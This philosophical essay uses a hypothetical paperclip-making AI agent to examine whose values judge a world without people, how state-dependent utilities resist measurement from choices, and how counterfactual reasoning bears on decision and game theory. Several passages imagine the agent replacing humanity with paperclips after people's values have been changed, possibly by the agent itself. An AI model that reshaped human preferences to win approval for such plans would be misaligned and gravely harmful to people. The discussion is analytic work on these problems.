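If we judge a world without people by human values, it may seem to follow that it is worthless, because it does humans no good. Richard and Val Routley set out the reasoning behind this in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979). The argument is that valuers' interests determine their preferences, which determine what has value, and that because valuers are human, human interests determine what has value.

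The conclusion follows, but the Routleys reject the second premise. They compare it with the familiar argument that people always act for their own advantage because they always act on their own preferences. But a person can prefer to do something that isn't to their advantage, such as joining a resistance movement at great personal risk. Similarly, people who campaign to protect a wilderness they never expect to visit are acting on human values without serving any obvious human interest. A defender of the premise can say that these people have an "interest" in knowing that the wilderness exists. But in that sense, an interest is anything somebody values, and the conclusion becomes the platitude that what people value determines what has value.

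We can therefore judge the world of unused paperclips by our own values without asking what the clips would do for us. Most people would still call it a bad world, but their reason could be that they care whether people exist, rather than that nobody is left to benefit from the clips.

### Who are "we"?

David Lewis, whose ranking of possible worlds we used to evaluate counterfactuals, also proposed a definition of value. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he held that something of a suitable kind is a value if and only if we are disposed to value it under ideal conditions. We can have a disposition that never shows itself, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Lewis took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. His ideal conditions were the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance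 with the thing being judged. To find out whether idle paperclips are a value, we would have to imagine a world of them as vividly and completely as we could and see whether we wanted to want it.

One question Lewis said his definition raises is who "we" are. When we apply the definition to an imagined scenario, the word can mean either the people who actually exist, with the dispositions they actually have, or the people in the scenario. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) mention the same choice in theories of colour. Suppose that being green is a matter of how things look to human beings, and that our eyes changed so that grass looked red. Grass would stop being green if the standard changed along with our eyes, but not if "green" is fixed to how things look to us as we actually are.

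If "we" means whoever lives in the world being judged, then a world without people has no "we", and the definition again either gives no verdict or implies that nothing there has value. If "we" means the same people whichever world is being judged, the definition still applies to a world without people, because the people imagining it don't have to be in it.

Even when we fix who "we" refers to, our current opinions can be wrong, because the definition refers to what we would value under ideal conditions, and we may not have imagined the empty world very well. If we would value unused paperclips once we were better acquainted with them, then they are already a value, even though we haven't recognized it yet.

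We might also disagree even under ideal conditions. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this a recurring problem for theories of Lewis's type. If full acquaintance with Moore's two worlds would leave half of us caring which existed and the other half indifferent, then the question of what we are disposed to value has no single answer. Somebody would have to choose a smaller group whose values count, and that choice could decide whether one world is judged better than the other.

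The Routleys tried to avoid basing value on the preferences of any actual group. In a note to their 1979 paper, they say that values always depend on the preference rankings of valuers, but that these valuers are ideal and need not exist. An empty world can then have value even if nobody there or here cares about it. But we can imagine an ideal valuer who loves paperclips as easily as one who loves forests, and the proposal supports both unless something else determines which imaginary valuers count.

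### The people who came to love idle paperclips

The choice between a fixed and a varying "we" matters most when a scenario changes people's values before it removes the people. Suppose that over two generations everyone comes to love unused paperclips for their own sake. They still clip their papers together, but they consider a clip in use spoiled. The agent offers to replace all the people with 10 million clips that nobody will ever touch, and they gladly accept. If they refused, they would live on with 1 million clips, all in use.

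Suppose that by our values, the survival of people is worth 100 points, each million clips in use is worth 1 point, and idle clips are worth nothing. By the converts' values, the survival of people is worth 20 points, each million idle clips is worth 10 points, and clips in use are worth nothing.

| Whose values we use | People stay | People are replaced | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ours | 101 | 0 | People stay |
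| The converts', as they decide | 20 | 100 | Replacement |
| Those of whoever is alive afterwards, with an empty world scored as zero | 20 | 0 | People stay |
| The same, with an empty world left unscored | 20 | none | No comparison |

Replacing the people is the worst option by our values and the best by theirs, although the facts are the same in both rows. The last two rows show that "the values held in the scenario" is ambiguous, because it could mean the values held before or after the replacement. If we consult only the survivors and count an empty world as zero, we reject the replacement, although everyone in the scenario wants it. Elliot's suggestion that a valuer can live at any time doesn't resolve the ambiguity. The converts treasured the clips and we may detest them, so the heap would be both valuable and vile, or valuable for them and vile for us.

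It also matters how the people were converted. If they learned something about paperclips that we have missed, the ideal conditions in Lewis's definition might bring us round to their view, and the first row would change. If the machine put something in the water, they would have learned nothing that could persuade us. An agent that let "we" vary would have no reason to care about this difference, and it could make any plan acceptable by first changing what people accept. (Whether an agent would judge changes to its *own* goals in the same permissive way is a separate matter.)

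The fixed reading is also awkward because people in an earlier century who fixed "we" to themselves would have judged our society by their values and seen some of what we regard as moral progress as decay. They could appeal to ideal conditions, as we can, but that would help only if knowing our society better would have changed their minds.

### Would approval make it right?

The philosopher Simon Blackburn argued in the 1980s for holding our values fixed. He was defending the view that moral judgements express attitudes rather than describe facts, and critics had complained that on this view cruelty would become acceptable if we all came to approve of it. Blackburn considered someone who says "if we had different sentiments, it would be right to kick dogs". If moral judgements express attitudes, this speaker is expressing a willingness to let people's feelings about kicking dogs settle whether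 to kick them. Decent people don't have that attitude. They object to kicking dogs because it hurts the dogs, and it would hurt just as much if everybody enjoyed watching. So someone with ordinary attitudes should say that kicking dogs would still be wrong, even if they believe that all moral judgement comes from attitudes.

On this argument, we shouldn't conclude that replacing people would be fine merely because the people in the scenario come to approve of it. We should judge what the replacement would do by the attitudes we have now.

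Unlike the dogs, however, the people facing replacement have agreed to it. Many of us think that what people want for themselves matters, as well as whether they live or die. If we gave 150 points to respecting the converts' decision, replacement would win 150 to 101 by our own values. We would still be judging by those values, which would give weight to the converts' approval as a fact about the people affected. We can learn from Blackburn's argument which values to use, but not how much weight those values give to consent.

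Nick Zangwill objected in the 1990s to Blackburn's explanation of how morality is independent of our attitudes. On Blackburn's account, someone who thinks that approval would make cruelty right has a nasty moral opinion. Zangwill thought that such a person had misunderstood the concept of wrongness. If he was right, the independence is part of that concept and can't depend on our happening to have decent attitudes.

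The converts can also use Blackburn's argument. They can say that replacing people with paperclips would have been right even if people had gone on preferring themselves, and their attitudes entitle them to say this just as ours entitle us to deny it. A defender of Blackburn can answer that we have to judge by some set of values, and that hearing the converts' claim gives us no reason to agree with it. That seems correct, but it only justifies each side in keeping its own verdict and gives no reason to prefer ours apart from its being ours.

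### Wanting satisfied people and wanting what people want

Preference utilitarians face a version of the same choice. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) debate it with each other in *Value Based on Preferences*. Both hold that value depends on preferences, but Österberg locates the value in the satisfaction of people's preferences (the satisfaction reading), while Rabinowicz locates it in the states that people prefer (the object reading). If I want the rainforests to survive, what is good in itself is my getting what I want, according to Österberg, or the survival of the forests, according to Rabinowicz.

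They connect each reading with a way of taking other people into account. A benevolent spectator stands back and wishes everybody well without wanting the particular things they want. A participant enters into each person's point of view and adopts their preferences, so the things that person wants come to seem attractive in themselves. McNaughton and Garrard doubt that the spectator leads to the satisfaction reading. They ask why, if standing back makes us stop caring about the things people want, we would still care that people get them.

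The two readings lead to different verdicts when people in a scenario want something different from what we actually want. Rabinowicz supposes that we want the rainforests to survive even in circumstances where we would no longer care about them. On his reading, their survival would still be good in those circumstances, though it would satisfy nobody. Van Roojen (1996) concludes that, in general, we should give the people in the scenario what they want there on the satisfaction reading, but what we actually want on the object reading. In the paperclip case, the people would all rather be paperclips. Replacing them is better on the satisfaction reading, provided that a preference can be satisfied after its owner has died, but keeping them is better on the object reading.

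The object reading can give advice that goes against the wishes of everybody affected, which is odd for a form of utilitarianism. Van Roojen doubts that it is one, and so do McNaughton and Garrard. Utilitarians care about how well people's lives go. On the object reading, our actual preferences determine a list of good things, and the list then applies everywhere, including to worlds with no preferences in them. McNaughton and Garrard argue that, on this reading, if we preferred a world without any sentient beings, such a world would be good, though there would be nobody in it for whom it was good.

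Van Roojen also questions why our actual preferences should have this privilege. Preferences can be mistaken, so a careful version of the theory would use only those we would have with full information and sound reasoning. If everybody, here and in every scenario, would agree under those conditions, it makes no difference whose preferences we fix. If we and the converts would still disagree after correcting every mistake, we have no grounds for saying they got it wrong, and he thinks we should conclude that value is relative to the valuer. He suggests that the object reading could drop the privilege altogether. The things a person wants might themselves make up that person's good, in which case somebody who cared about the converts would want, for their sake, a world of paperclips with no converts in it.

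## How does decision theory put a number on a state nobody has experienced?

Suppose we have settled whose values to use, and that person says a paperclip in a world without people is worth something, but less than a clip on her desk. To compare plans, we need to know how much less. She has never been in an empty world, so we can't record her reaction to one. Decision theorists usually look at her choices between bets. If she would swap a bet that yields five clips in an empty world for one that yields a single clip in a world with people, that tells us something about how much she values those clips. But the swap also reflects how likely she thinks each world is, and her values and her probabilities are hard to separate.

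### Savage's acts

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard method in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He starts with a set of states and a set of consequences (his word for outcomes). An act is any function that assigns a consequence to every state, and the agent ranks all the acts. Savage proved that if the ranking obeys certain postulates, we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility. In this representation, each event has a single probability, and the utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

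Decision theorists infer a person's probabilities and utilities from her preferences between bets. If she would rather win a prize when it rains than win the same prize when a coin lands heads, she thinks rain is more likely than heads. To measure her utilities, we assign 1 to the best consequence and 0 to the worst. If she is indifferent between getting an idle clip for certain and a bet with a 30% chance of the best consequence and a 70% chance of the worst, the idle clip has a utility of 0.3.

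Savage's method requires a person to rank every possible act, where an act assigns a consequence to each state. Suppose there are two states, "a reader exists" and "no reader exists", and three consequences, "paper neatly clipped for a reader", "a clip in a drawer" and "no clip". There are then 3 × 3 = 9 acts. Three of them deliver neatly clipped paper to a reader in the state where no reader exists. One of those three is a constant act, which has that consequence in both states. Nobody could perform it, but the person must still rank it, because Savage measures the utility of a consequence by comparing bets with the act that yields that consequence for certain.

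Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, show that Savage's own example has this problem. A man has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. If he breaks it into the bowl, he either gets a six-egg omelette or ruins the other five eggs. The constant act for "six-egg omelette" would have to produce a good six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. We could replace the omelette with a sum of money he values equally, since he can receive money in either state. But Savage's system was attractive because it could evaluate things other than money.

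Gaifman and Liu's solution needs only two constant acts, a better one and a worse one. For any act ranked between them, we look for an event that makes the act exactly as good as a bet that gives the better constant if the event happens and the worse one if it doesn't. The probability of that event is the act's utility. They show that this is enough for any problem with finitely many events, acts and consequences, so nobody has to imagine serving a reader who doesn't exist.

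In the paperclip case, the two constants could be "a clip in a drawer" and "no clip", since both are possible with or without people. But if a clip in a drawer is worth less when nobody is left to open it, the value of the act changes with the state even though the object stays the same. Gaifman and Liu remove the impossible acts, but their method still needs a prize whose worth doesn't depend on the state.

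### The husband's bet

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in a 1971 letter to Leonard Savage, later published (Aumann, 1987). His example is a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation and who can bet on whether she survives. Since he would have little use for money without her, he may prefer to bet on her survival even if he thinks she is as likely to die as to live.

Savage replied that the difficulties were serious, but he was prepared to live with them until something better came along. He proposed including the state in the consequence. The husband then wins either "$50 and she has recovered" or "$50 and she has died", and these can have different utilities. This creates more impossible acts, such as one that yields "$50 and she has recovered" in the state where she dies. Savage accepted this too, and told Aumann he could contemplate the lady dying medically and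 yet returning to her husband in good health.

In *Do bets reveal beliefs*, Baccelli (2015) objects to the impossible acts and to how Savage's remedy rules out state-dependent utility by definition. Economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health, and a theory should be able to express that assumption. Baccelli works through four ways the husband might react to his wife's death. In each, a prize of *x* dollars is worth *x* to him if she lives.

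| Without her he would be | Worth of *x* dollars if she dies | His real probability that she dies | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious | √*x* | 1/2 | Different beliefs at different stakes |
| Ascetic | −*x* | 1/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every *x* | 1/2 | She has no chance of dying |
| Downhearted | *x*/2 | 1/2 | She is twice as likely to live as to die |

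The cautious husband can bet on his wife's death or on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives. With a $100 prize, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the other is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he seems to think her death is less likely than the other event. With a $9 prize, the bets are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he seems to think the opposite. The cautious and ascetic husbands each break one of Savage's postulates, which would alert an observer to the problem. The other two husbands obey all the postulates, so the observer would get a definite but wrong probability with no sign of the error.

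### Same choices, different beliefs

Two paperclip agents illustrate the same problem. The optimist puts the probability that no humans will remain at 0.1, and values a clip at 1 either way. The pessimist puts the probability at 0.5, and values a clip at 0.2 if there are no humans and 1.8 if there are.

| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| No humans: probability × value of a clip | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
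| Humans: probability × value of a clip | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 |

If a bet pays *x* clips without humans and *y* clips with them, both agents score it at 0.1*x* + 0.9*y*. Both would prefer one clip with humans, which scores 0.9, to eight without them, which score 0.8, but they would prefer ten without humans, which score 1. Since they agree about every bet of this kind, we could not tell them apart by watching them choose between such bets.

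There are infinitely many agents like these. We can multiply the probability of each state by any positive factor and divide the utilities in that state by the same factor, as long as the new probabilities add up to 1. To get from the optimist to the pessimist, we multiply the probability of the state without humans by 5 and the probability of the state with humans by 5/9, then divide the utilities to match.

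Savage's method assigns both agents a probability of 0.1 because it assumes that a clip is worth the same in every state. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) uses currencies to show how much the probabilities depend on which prize we assume has constant value. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 150 in the other, and someone's choices imply even odds if we assume that a dollar is worth the same to her in both. If we instead assume that a yen is worth the same to her in both, the same choices imply probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. We can't tell from her choices which assumption is right.

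An engineer who estimated the risk of extinction from the pessimist's bets would therefore report 10%, although the pessimist believes it is 50%. The common defence of Savage's method, that it still predicts the agent's behaviour, holds for bets, where the agent can't affect which state it ends up in, but not for the expansion plan, which makes the empty world more likely.

We could also try to tell the two agents apart by asking what they believe, but economists distrust this method because people may not act on the beliefs they report. Baccelli favours an approach by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, in which agents choose between hypothetical lotteries with stated probabilities. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether humans exist, and the agent can have either ten clips if they don't or two clips if they do. The optimist compares 0.5 × 10 × 1 = 5 with 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1 and takes the ten.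 The pessimist compares 0.5 × 10 × 0.2 = 1 with 0.5 × 2 × 1.8 = 1.8 and takes the two. With more questions like this, we could find the relative value of a clip in each state, then work out each agent's probabilities from the original bets.

The optimist can't make this choice, because it doesn't believe the odds are even. It can only tell us what it would choose if it did. Baccelli accepts this drawback and argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices.

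The economist Jacques Drèze proposed studying agents who can influence the states. Suppose each agent has 100 clips whatever happens, and can pay to lower the probability of an empty world by 0.1. The optimist's clips are worth 100 either way, so they give it no reason to pay. The pessimist's clips are worth 180 with humans and 20 without, so it would gain 0.1 × 160 = 16. An agent might also pay because it wants people to exist for their own sake, but we can check for that by giving it 200 clips. The part of its payment that depends on clips would double to 32, while the rest would stay the same. We would still need to know how far the agent thinks its payment changes the probability, and the method is no use for Aumann's husband, who can't affect the operation. (Programs that try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour run into the same difficulty.)

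### Jeffrey's desirabilities

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey did without Savage's separate sets of acts, states and consequences. In his theory, "the agent expands", "people survive" and "the clips go unused" are all propositions, and each has both a probability and a desirability. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, state his formula in terms of possible worlds:

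Des(*A*) = Σ Des(*w*) × Prob(*w* | *A*), summing over all worlds *w*.

Desirability is the same kind of weighted average as expected utility, but it applies to any proposition, not only to acts. Suppose that if the factory made one more clip, there would be a 75% chance that a reader used it (desirability 4) and a 25% chance that it lay idle (desirability 0). The desirability of making one more clip is then 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.

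Jeffrey's theory doesn't require an agent to rank a clip that serves a reader in a world without readers, because no possible world fits that description. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts this as an advantage over Savage's theory. Jeffrey's theory also handles the expansion plan without special treatment, since it treats an act as a proposition that the agent can make true, and an act may change the probability of anything else.

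The total also doesn't depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. Suppose we split the idle case into a 15% chance that the clip ends up in a drawer, with desirability 2, and a 10% chance that it ends up in a river, with desirability −3. These contribute 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so the total is still 3. In Savage's theory, by contrast, a coarse description of the consequences can lead to different advice from a detailed one.

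Jeffrey's theory avoids the impossible acts but doesn't solve the problem of the optimist and the pessimist. In his theory, preferences generally don't determine the unique set of probabilities that Savage claimed to deliver, unless desirabilities have no limit in either direction. Someone who gives human survival a probability of 0.5, with desirabilities of 1 for survival and −1 for extinction, can rank every proposition in the same order as someone who gives survival a probability of 0.75, with desirabilities of 2/3 and −2.

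Jeffrey's theory also requires the agent to assign probabilities to its own acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi argued that such probabilities make no sense, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz defended them.

A more practical worry is that the formula rates an act by how welcome news of it would be. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether any people are left, but knows that factories with living customers usually polish their clips. Learning that it was about to polish its own clips would be good news, because it would suggest that people are left. The formula therefore favours polishing, even though polishing has no effect on whether anyone is alive. Joyce and others have built versions of Jeffrey's theory that count only what an act would cause.

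### When it matters what would have happened otherwise

Jeffrey's theory also lacks a way to evaluate counterfactuals. He tried to add them and failed, and wrote of the problem, "I expect it's unsolvable." Bradley and Stefánsson think he was too pessimistic. They also think we need counterfactuals, because the value of what happens can depend on what would otherwise have happened.

In their example, Ann and Bob need a kidney equally badly and the hospital has only one. Many of us would rather the hospital tossed a coin than simply gave the kidney to either patient. But if a coin toss is just a 50% chance that Ann gets the kidney and a 50% chance that Bob does, its expected utility is the average of the utilities of those two outcomes, which can't be higher than both.

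Bradley and Stefánsson therefore evaluate what happens together with what would have happened under some other supposition. For example, "Bob gets the kidney, but Ann would have got it if the coin had landed the other way" might have desirability 1, and "Bob gets the kidney, and would have got it anyway" might have desirability 0. The same values apply with the names swapped. Tossing the coin then has desirability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and giving the kidney to either patient without a toss has desirability 0. Bradley and Stefánsson prove that preferences like these are consistent with Jeffrey's axioms.

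Bradley and Stefánsson explain the Allais paradox in the same way. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets. Most people prefer £2,400 for certain to a gamble in which one ticket pays nothing, 33 pay £2,500 and 66 pay £2,400. Yet most also prefer 33 tickets that pay £2,500 to 34 that pay £2,400, when all the other tickets pay nothing. No assignment of utilities to the prizes permits both preferences, because the second choice differs from the first only in that 66 tickets pay nothing instead of £2,400 under both options. On their account, winning nothing is worse when you would certainly have won something had you chosen differently.

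The value of a world without people could depend on such facts too. Suppose the agent expanded and everyone died. We might think this was worse if people would have survived under the modest plan than if a meteor would have killed them anyway, even though the ruins and the 10 million clips could be identical in both cases.

John Broome asks how something that never happens can affect the value of something that does. The economist Paul Samuelson had made a similar point about coin tosses. Because a coin that lands heads doesn't land tails, he saw no reason why what we would have got on tails should affect our judgement of what we get on heads. Broome can still allow for the kidney case by describing the outcomes more fully, so that "Bob gets the kidney fairly" differs from "Bob gets the kidney unfairly". Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this doesn't explain what makes one of them fair, and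 that adding any description we like can make any choice look rational. The first reply seems stronger, since their own theory also lets an agent care about almost any counterfactual. In *Desirability of Conditionals* (2016), Stefánsson argues that we can't reduce the desirability of a counterfactual to that of factual propositions.

They also argue that Samuelson's principle isn't enough to support ordinary expected utility theory. The theory also requires that we can value what would happen in each state separately and add up the results. They prove that an agent can do this only if it treats what would happen in one state as probabilistically independent of what would happen in the others, which is often unreasonable. Suppose a prize is in exactly one of two boxes. If you learn that you would win by opening the left box, you can infer that you would lose by opening the right one.

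In *Contra Counterfactism*, Alan Hájek attacks a different part of the theory. He returns to the unflipped coin and criticises a family of views, inspired by Stalnaker, on which there is an exact number of heads that I *would* have got in 1,000 tosses. He attributes these views to Bradley and Stefánsson, among others. The simple version of Bradley and Stefánsson's model does follow Stalnaker in this, though they say a more general version need not. Hájek's objection is less of a problem for the kidney case. We need to know only that the hospital would have given Ann the kidney if this toss had come up tails, not how another toss would have landed.

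### Valuing an experience you have never had

All these theories assume that the agent has preferences about the possibilities it is considering. L. A. Paul (2014) questions this in *Transformative Experience*. Some experiences are epistemically transformative, meaning we can't know what they are like until we have them. Tasting a durian for the first time is a minor example. Some of these experiences are also personally transformative, meaning they change what we care about. Paul imagines that you could become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say it's wonderful, but they can't convey what it is like, and they now have vampires' tastes. She thinks having a first child is similar.

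Paul starts from the idea that we want to make such choices by imagining what each future would be like for us and judging how much we would value living it. If we can't imagine a future, we can't assign it a value in this way, so the expected utility formula is missing a number it needs. She suggests choosing instead by whether we want to discover what the new life is like.

Richard Pettigrew (2015) replied that we can treat not knowing an experience's utility as ordinary uncertainty. Suppose a woman thinks parenthood has a 60% chance of having a utility of 10 for her and a 40% chance of having a utility of −5, perhaps because she has read surveys of people like her. Its expected utility is 6 − 2 = 4, so she should choose it over a childless life with a utility of 3. In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa similarly argue that we can form reasonable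 expectations about unfamiliar experiences from other evidence, including what people tell us.

Paul answers that someone who settles such a personal question with statistics about strangers has stopped deciding from her own point of view. This may be a real loss, but it doesn't show that her estimate is unreasonable. The vampires raise a harder problem. Their enthusiasm shows how much vampires value being vampires, but you still have to decide how much weight to give those values, as we did with the people who came to love idle paperclips.

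Paul's argument applies only when the value of an outcome depends on what it is like to live through it. Nobody lives through a world without people, so we aren't missing an experience that would let us judge its value. Parfit could want Venice to survive him without knowing what it would be like to be dead, and an agent that counts clips doesn't need to know what it is like to be among them. Paul's problem would arise for someone deciding whether to be the last human alive, alone with the machine and its 10 million clips.

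## How should an agent reason about a situation it is sure will not arise?

An agent that compares the modest plan with the expansion and picks the modest one may become certain that it will never expand. Part of its reason was the 95% chance that expansion would leave nobody alive. But once it gives the expansion a probability of zero, it can't work out that 95% in the ordinary way. The probability of B given A is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of A:

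P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Let A be "the agent expands" and B be "nobody remains". The probability of B given A is P(A and B)/P(A). If the agent is sure it won't expand, P(A) is 0, and P(A and B) is 0 too, because A and B can't be more likely together than A is alone. The ratio is then 0/0, which is undefined, and the same is true for any other B, such as "everybody remains". Jeffrey's desirability formula uses the same conditional probabilities, so the agent can't calculate how bad the expansion would be either.

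The agent's choices can't show us how it would value clips if it expanded. Suppose it is sure it won't expand, and it can have a bet that pays *x* clips if it does and *y* clips if it doesn't. If each clip is worth 1, the bet scores 0 × *x* + 1 × *y* = *y*, whether *x* is one or a billion. Expansion is then a null event, meaning that its outcomes don't affect the agent's choices. Events are normally null because the agent gives them probability zero, but in Aumann's example, a wife's death is null for her husband because no prize would matter to him without her.

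### A threat that nobody tests

It may seem harmless to have no view about events that won't happen. But suppose an established paperclip maker, the incumbent, has a town to itself, and a newcomer, the entrant, is thinking of opening a factory there. If the newcomer enters, the incumbent can fight a price war or accommodate it by sharing the market. The entrant's payoff comes first in each cell:

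| | Incumbent would fight | Incumbent would accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Entrant enters | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In one equilibrium here, the newcomer enters and the incumbent accommodates. In another, the incumbent plans to fight and the newcomer stays out. The newcomer would lose 1 by entering, and the incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans, so neither can gain by switching.

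In the second equilibrium, the price war is an unreached situation, a point the players' choices never lead to. The incumbent is sure it won't have to fight, so planning to fight doesn't lower its expected payoff. Yet that plan is the newcomer's only reason to stay away. The threat doesn't have to be certain. If the incumbent would fight with probability *q*, entering is worth −*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 2*q*, so the newcomer has no reason to enter when *q* is at least one half.

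Most people find this equilibrium suspicious, because an incumbent facing an actual rival would lose by fighting. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a test that rules it out. A subgame is a point in the game together with everything that could follow from it, and Selten's test requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the subgame after entry, the incumbent gets −1 from fighting and 1 from accommodating, so it should accommodate. The threat to fight therefore fails the test, and only the equilibrium with entry passes.

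We could also find that equilibrium by backward induction, which starts with the last choice and works towards the first. The incumbent would accommodate, so the newcomer enters for a payoff of 1 rather than 0. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) points out that Selten's definition never mentions backward induction, though it was plainly meant in part to identify when the method works. For players who maximise expected utility, we have little reason to distinguish the definition from the method. The two can give different results for agents that choose by some other rule, because such agents may find several options acceptable without finding them equally good.

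A threat can still work under Selten's test if the incumbent can bind itself in advance. If it signed a contract that forced it to fight, for example, the newcomer would stay out and the incumbent would get 2 instead of 1. But signing would be an extra move at the start, which makes it a different game. In the original game, the incumbent will still be free to choose when the newcomer arrives.

Selten and Leopold (1982), in *Subjunctive Conditionals in Decision and Game Theory*, explain that to check whether a course of action is optimal, we often have to ask what would happen if somebody acted suboptimally. A rational decision maker won't do that, so the check relies on counterfactuals. *Subjunctive conditionals and revealed preference* (1998) shows that this is awkward for anyone who treats utilities as only a summary of choices. In its classical model of a game, backward induction is still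 valid, but the relevant conditionals "do not even make sense".

### What to think of a player who does the unexpected

Backward induction seems to follow if the players are rational and know that the others are too. Aumann proved a precise version of this in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). If the players' rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, where each player sees all earlier moves, then play ends where backward induction predicts. Rationality is common knowledge when everybody knows that all the players are rational, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end.

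Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, illustrate the main worry with a game between Ann and Bob. Ann can stop at once, which gives her 2 and Bob 1. If she goes on, Bob can stop, which gives her 1 and him 6. If he goes on too, Ann chooses between an ending that gives her 7 and him 5 and one that gives them 6 each. She would take the 7, so Bob would stop to get 6 instead of 5. Ann should therefore stop at the start, although both of them would do better with either of the last two endings.

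Now suppose Ann goes on anyway. Bob has just seen a move that the reasoning ruled out. She may have made a mistake, in which case she may make another. Or she may doubt that Bob is rational, or that he expects her to take the 7. In any of these cases, rationality is no longer common knowledge, which the argument that Bob should stop had assumed. Binmore questioned backward induction on such grounds in 1987 and later wrote that the field had generally come to accept his claim that rational players need not follow it after somebody has departed from it. *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021) concedes in a footnote that players can't hold a common belief in rationality at every point of a game.

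A player is "substantively" rational if, for every point where it would be her turn, she would act rationally if play reached that point. At a conference round table in 1998, Aumann stated the theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward induction solution, and Robert Stalnaker then stated the theorem that it does not. According to Halpern, they were apparently using the same definitions, and both proofs were correct. *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (Halpern, 2000) traced the disagreement to how the two men interpreted "if play reached that point".

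A second game from Pacuit and Roy's lectures shows the difference. Ann moves first and can stop the game, which gives her and Bob 2 each. If she goes on, Bob can stop for 1 each. If he goes on, Ann can stop for 0 each or go on for 3 each. By backward induction, both should go on at every turn and get 3 each.

But suppose that Ann stops at once, that Bob would have stopped if she hadn't, and that Ann would have gone on at her last move. Both know all this. Ann's first move is rational, because she knows that going on would have earned her only 1. Is Bob's plan rational?

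On Aumann's reading, we judge the plan by what Bob actually knows. He knows that Ann would go on at her last move, so he ought to go on and get 3, and his plan to stop is irrational. On Stalnaker's reading, we judge it by what Bob would believe if Ann had gone on. He had been sure she would stop, so he would have been wrong about her and might suspect that she would also do something odd at her last move, leaving them with 0. Stopping for 1 could then be rational. On this reading, everyone can be rational at every point, and everyone can know it, yet they still end up with 2 each instead of 3.

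Halpern captures both readings with a function that picks the closest state in which play reaches a given point, much as Stalnaker's theory of conditionals picks the closest world. It has to meet three conditions:

1. Play does reach that point in the selected state.
2. If play already reaches the point in the actual state, the function selects the actual state.
3. From that point on, the players' strategies are the same in both states.

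These conditions allow Stalnaker's counterexample. The function gives Aumann's result if we add a fourth, under which a player thinks no continuation possible in the selected state that she didn't already think possible in the actual one. Bob breaks the fourth condition when he starts to suspect Ann's last move. (Holding his beliefs about her strategy completely fixed would also require the converse, but Halpern notes that the theorem doesn't need it. All of this is for games in which no two endings have the same payoff.)

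An unexpected move by Ann shouldn't change what Bob expects next if her finger slipped, but he would be foolish to ignore it if she went on deliberately. Stalnaker's reading seems better as a general account, since Bob would have seen the move by the time he had to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* quotes his view that other people's acts are, like natural disasters, facts about an uncertain world. We normally revise our beliefs after being wrong about such facts.

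Later results show that backward induction can rest on much weaker assumptions. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, considered a longer game of the same kind as Ann and Bob's first one. In that game, it is enough that the players have common knowledge at the start that everyone will choose rationally at the points they actually reach. Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, require knowledge of the players' rationality only at later points, so a past mistake doesn't undermine the argument. Battigalli and De Vito (2021) separate what players do from what they planned, so a surprising move can count as unintentional. They also assume that players believe everyone will carry out their plans from then on. Another approach uses strong belief, which a player keeps until something contradicts it. Pacuit and Roy (2012)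 called this approach the dominant view.

The paperclip agent could face Bob's problem with its own past self. Suppose it was certain it would never expand, but now finds itself in an empty world among 10 million clips. It might assume that a momentary fault caused the expansion and that the rest of its beliefs still hold. Or it might suspect that somebody tampered with its goals, in which case it ought to distrust its current enthusiasm for more clips.

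### Supplying the missing numbers

One way to avoid dividing by zero is to assume that nothing has a probability of exactly zero because anyone can make a mistake. Selten took this approach in 1975. Suppose the newcomer intends to stay out but enters by accident with a small probability ε. The incumbent's two plans now score:

Fight: (1 − ε) × 2 + ε × (−1) = 2 − 3ε

Accommodate: (1 − ε) × 2 + ε × 1 = 2 − ε

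Accommodating is better however small ε is, so we can let ε shrink towards zero and apply the same verdict to a newcomer who never makes mistakes. Conditional probabilities can also stay the same as the chances behind them shrink. If the chance of expansion is one in a million, and the chance of expansion with nobody left is 0.95 in a million, then the probability that nobody is left, given expansion, is 95%. It remains 95% if both chances shrink in proportion.

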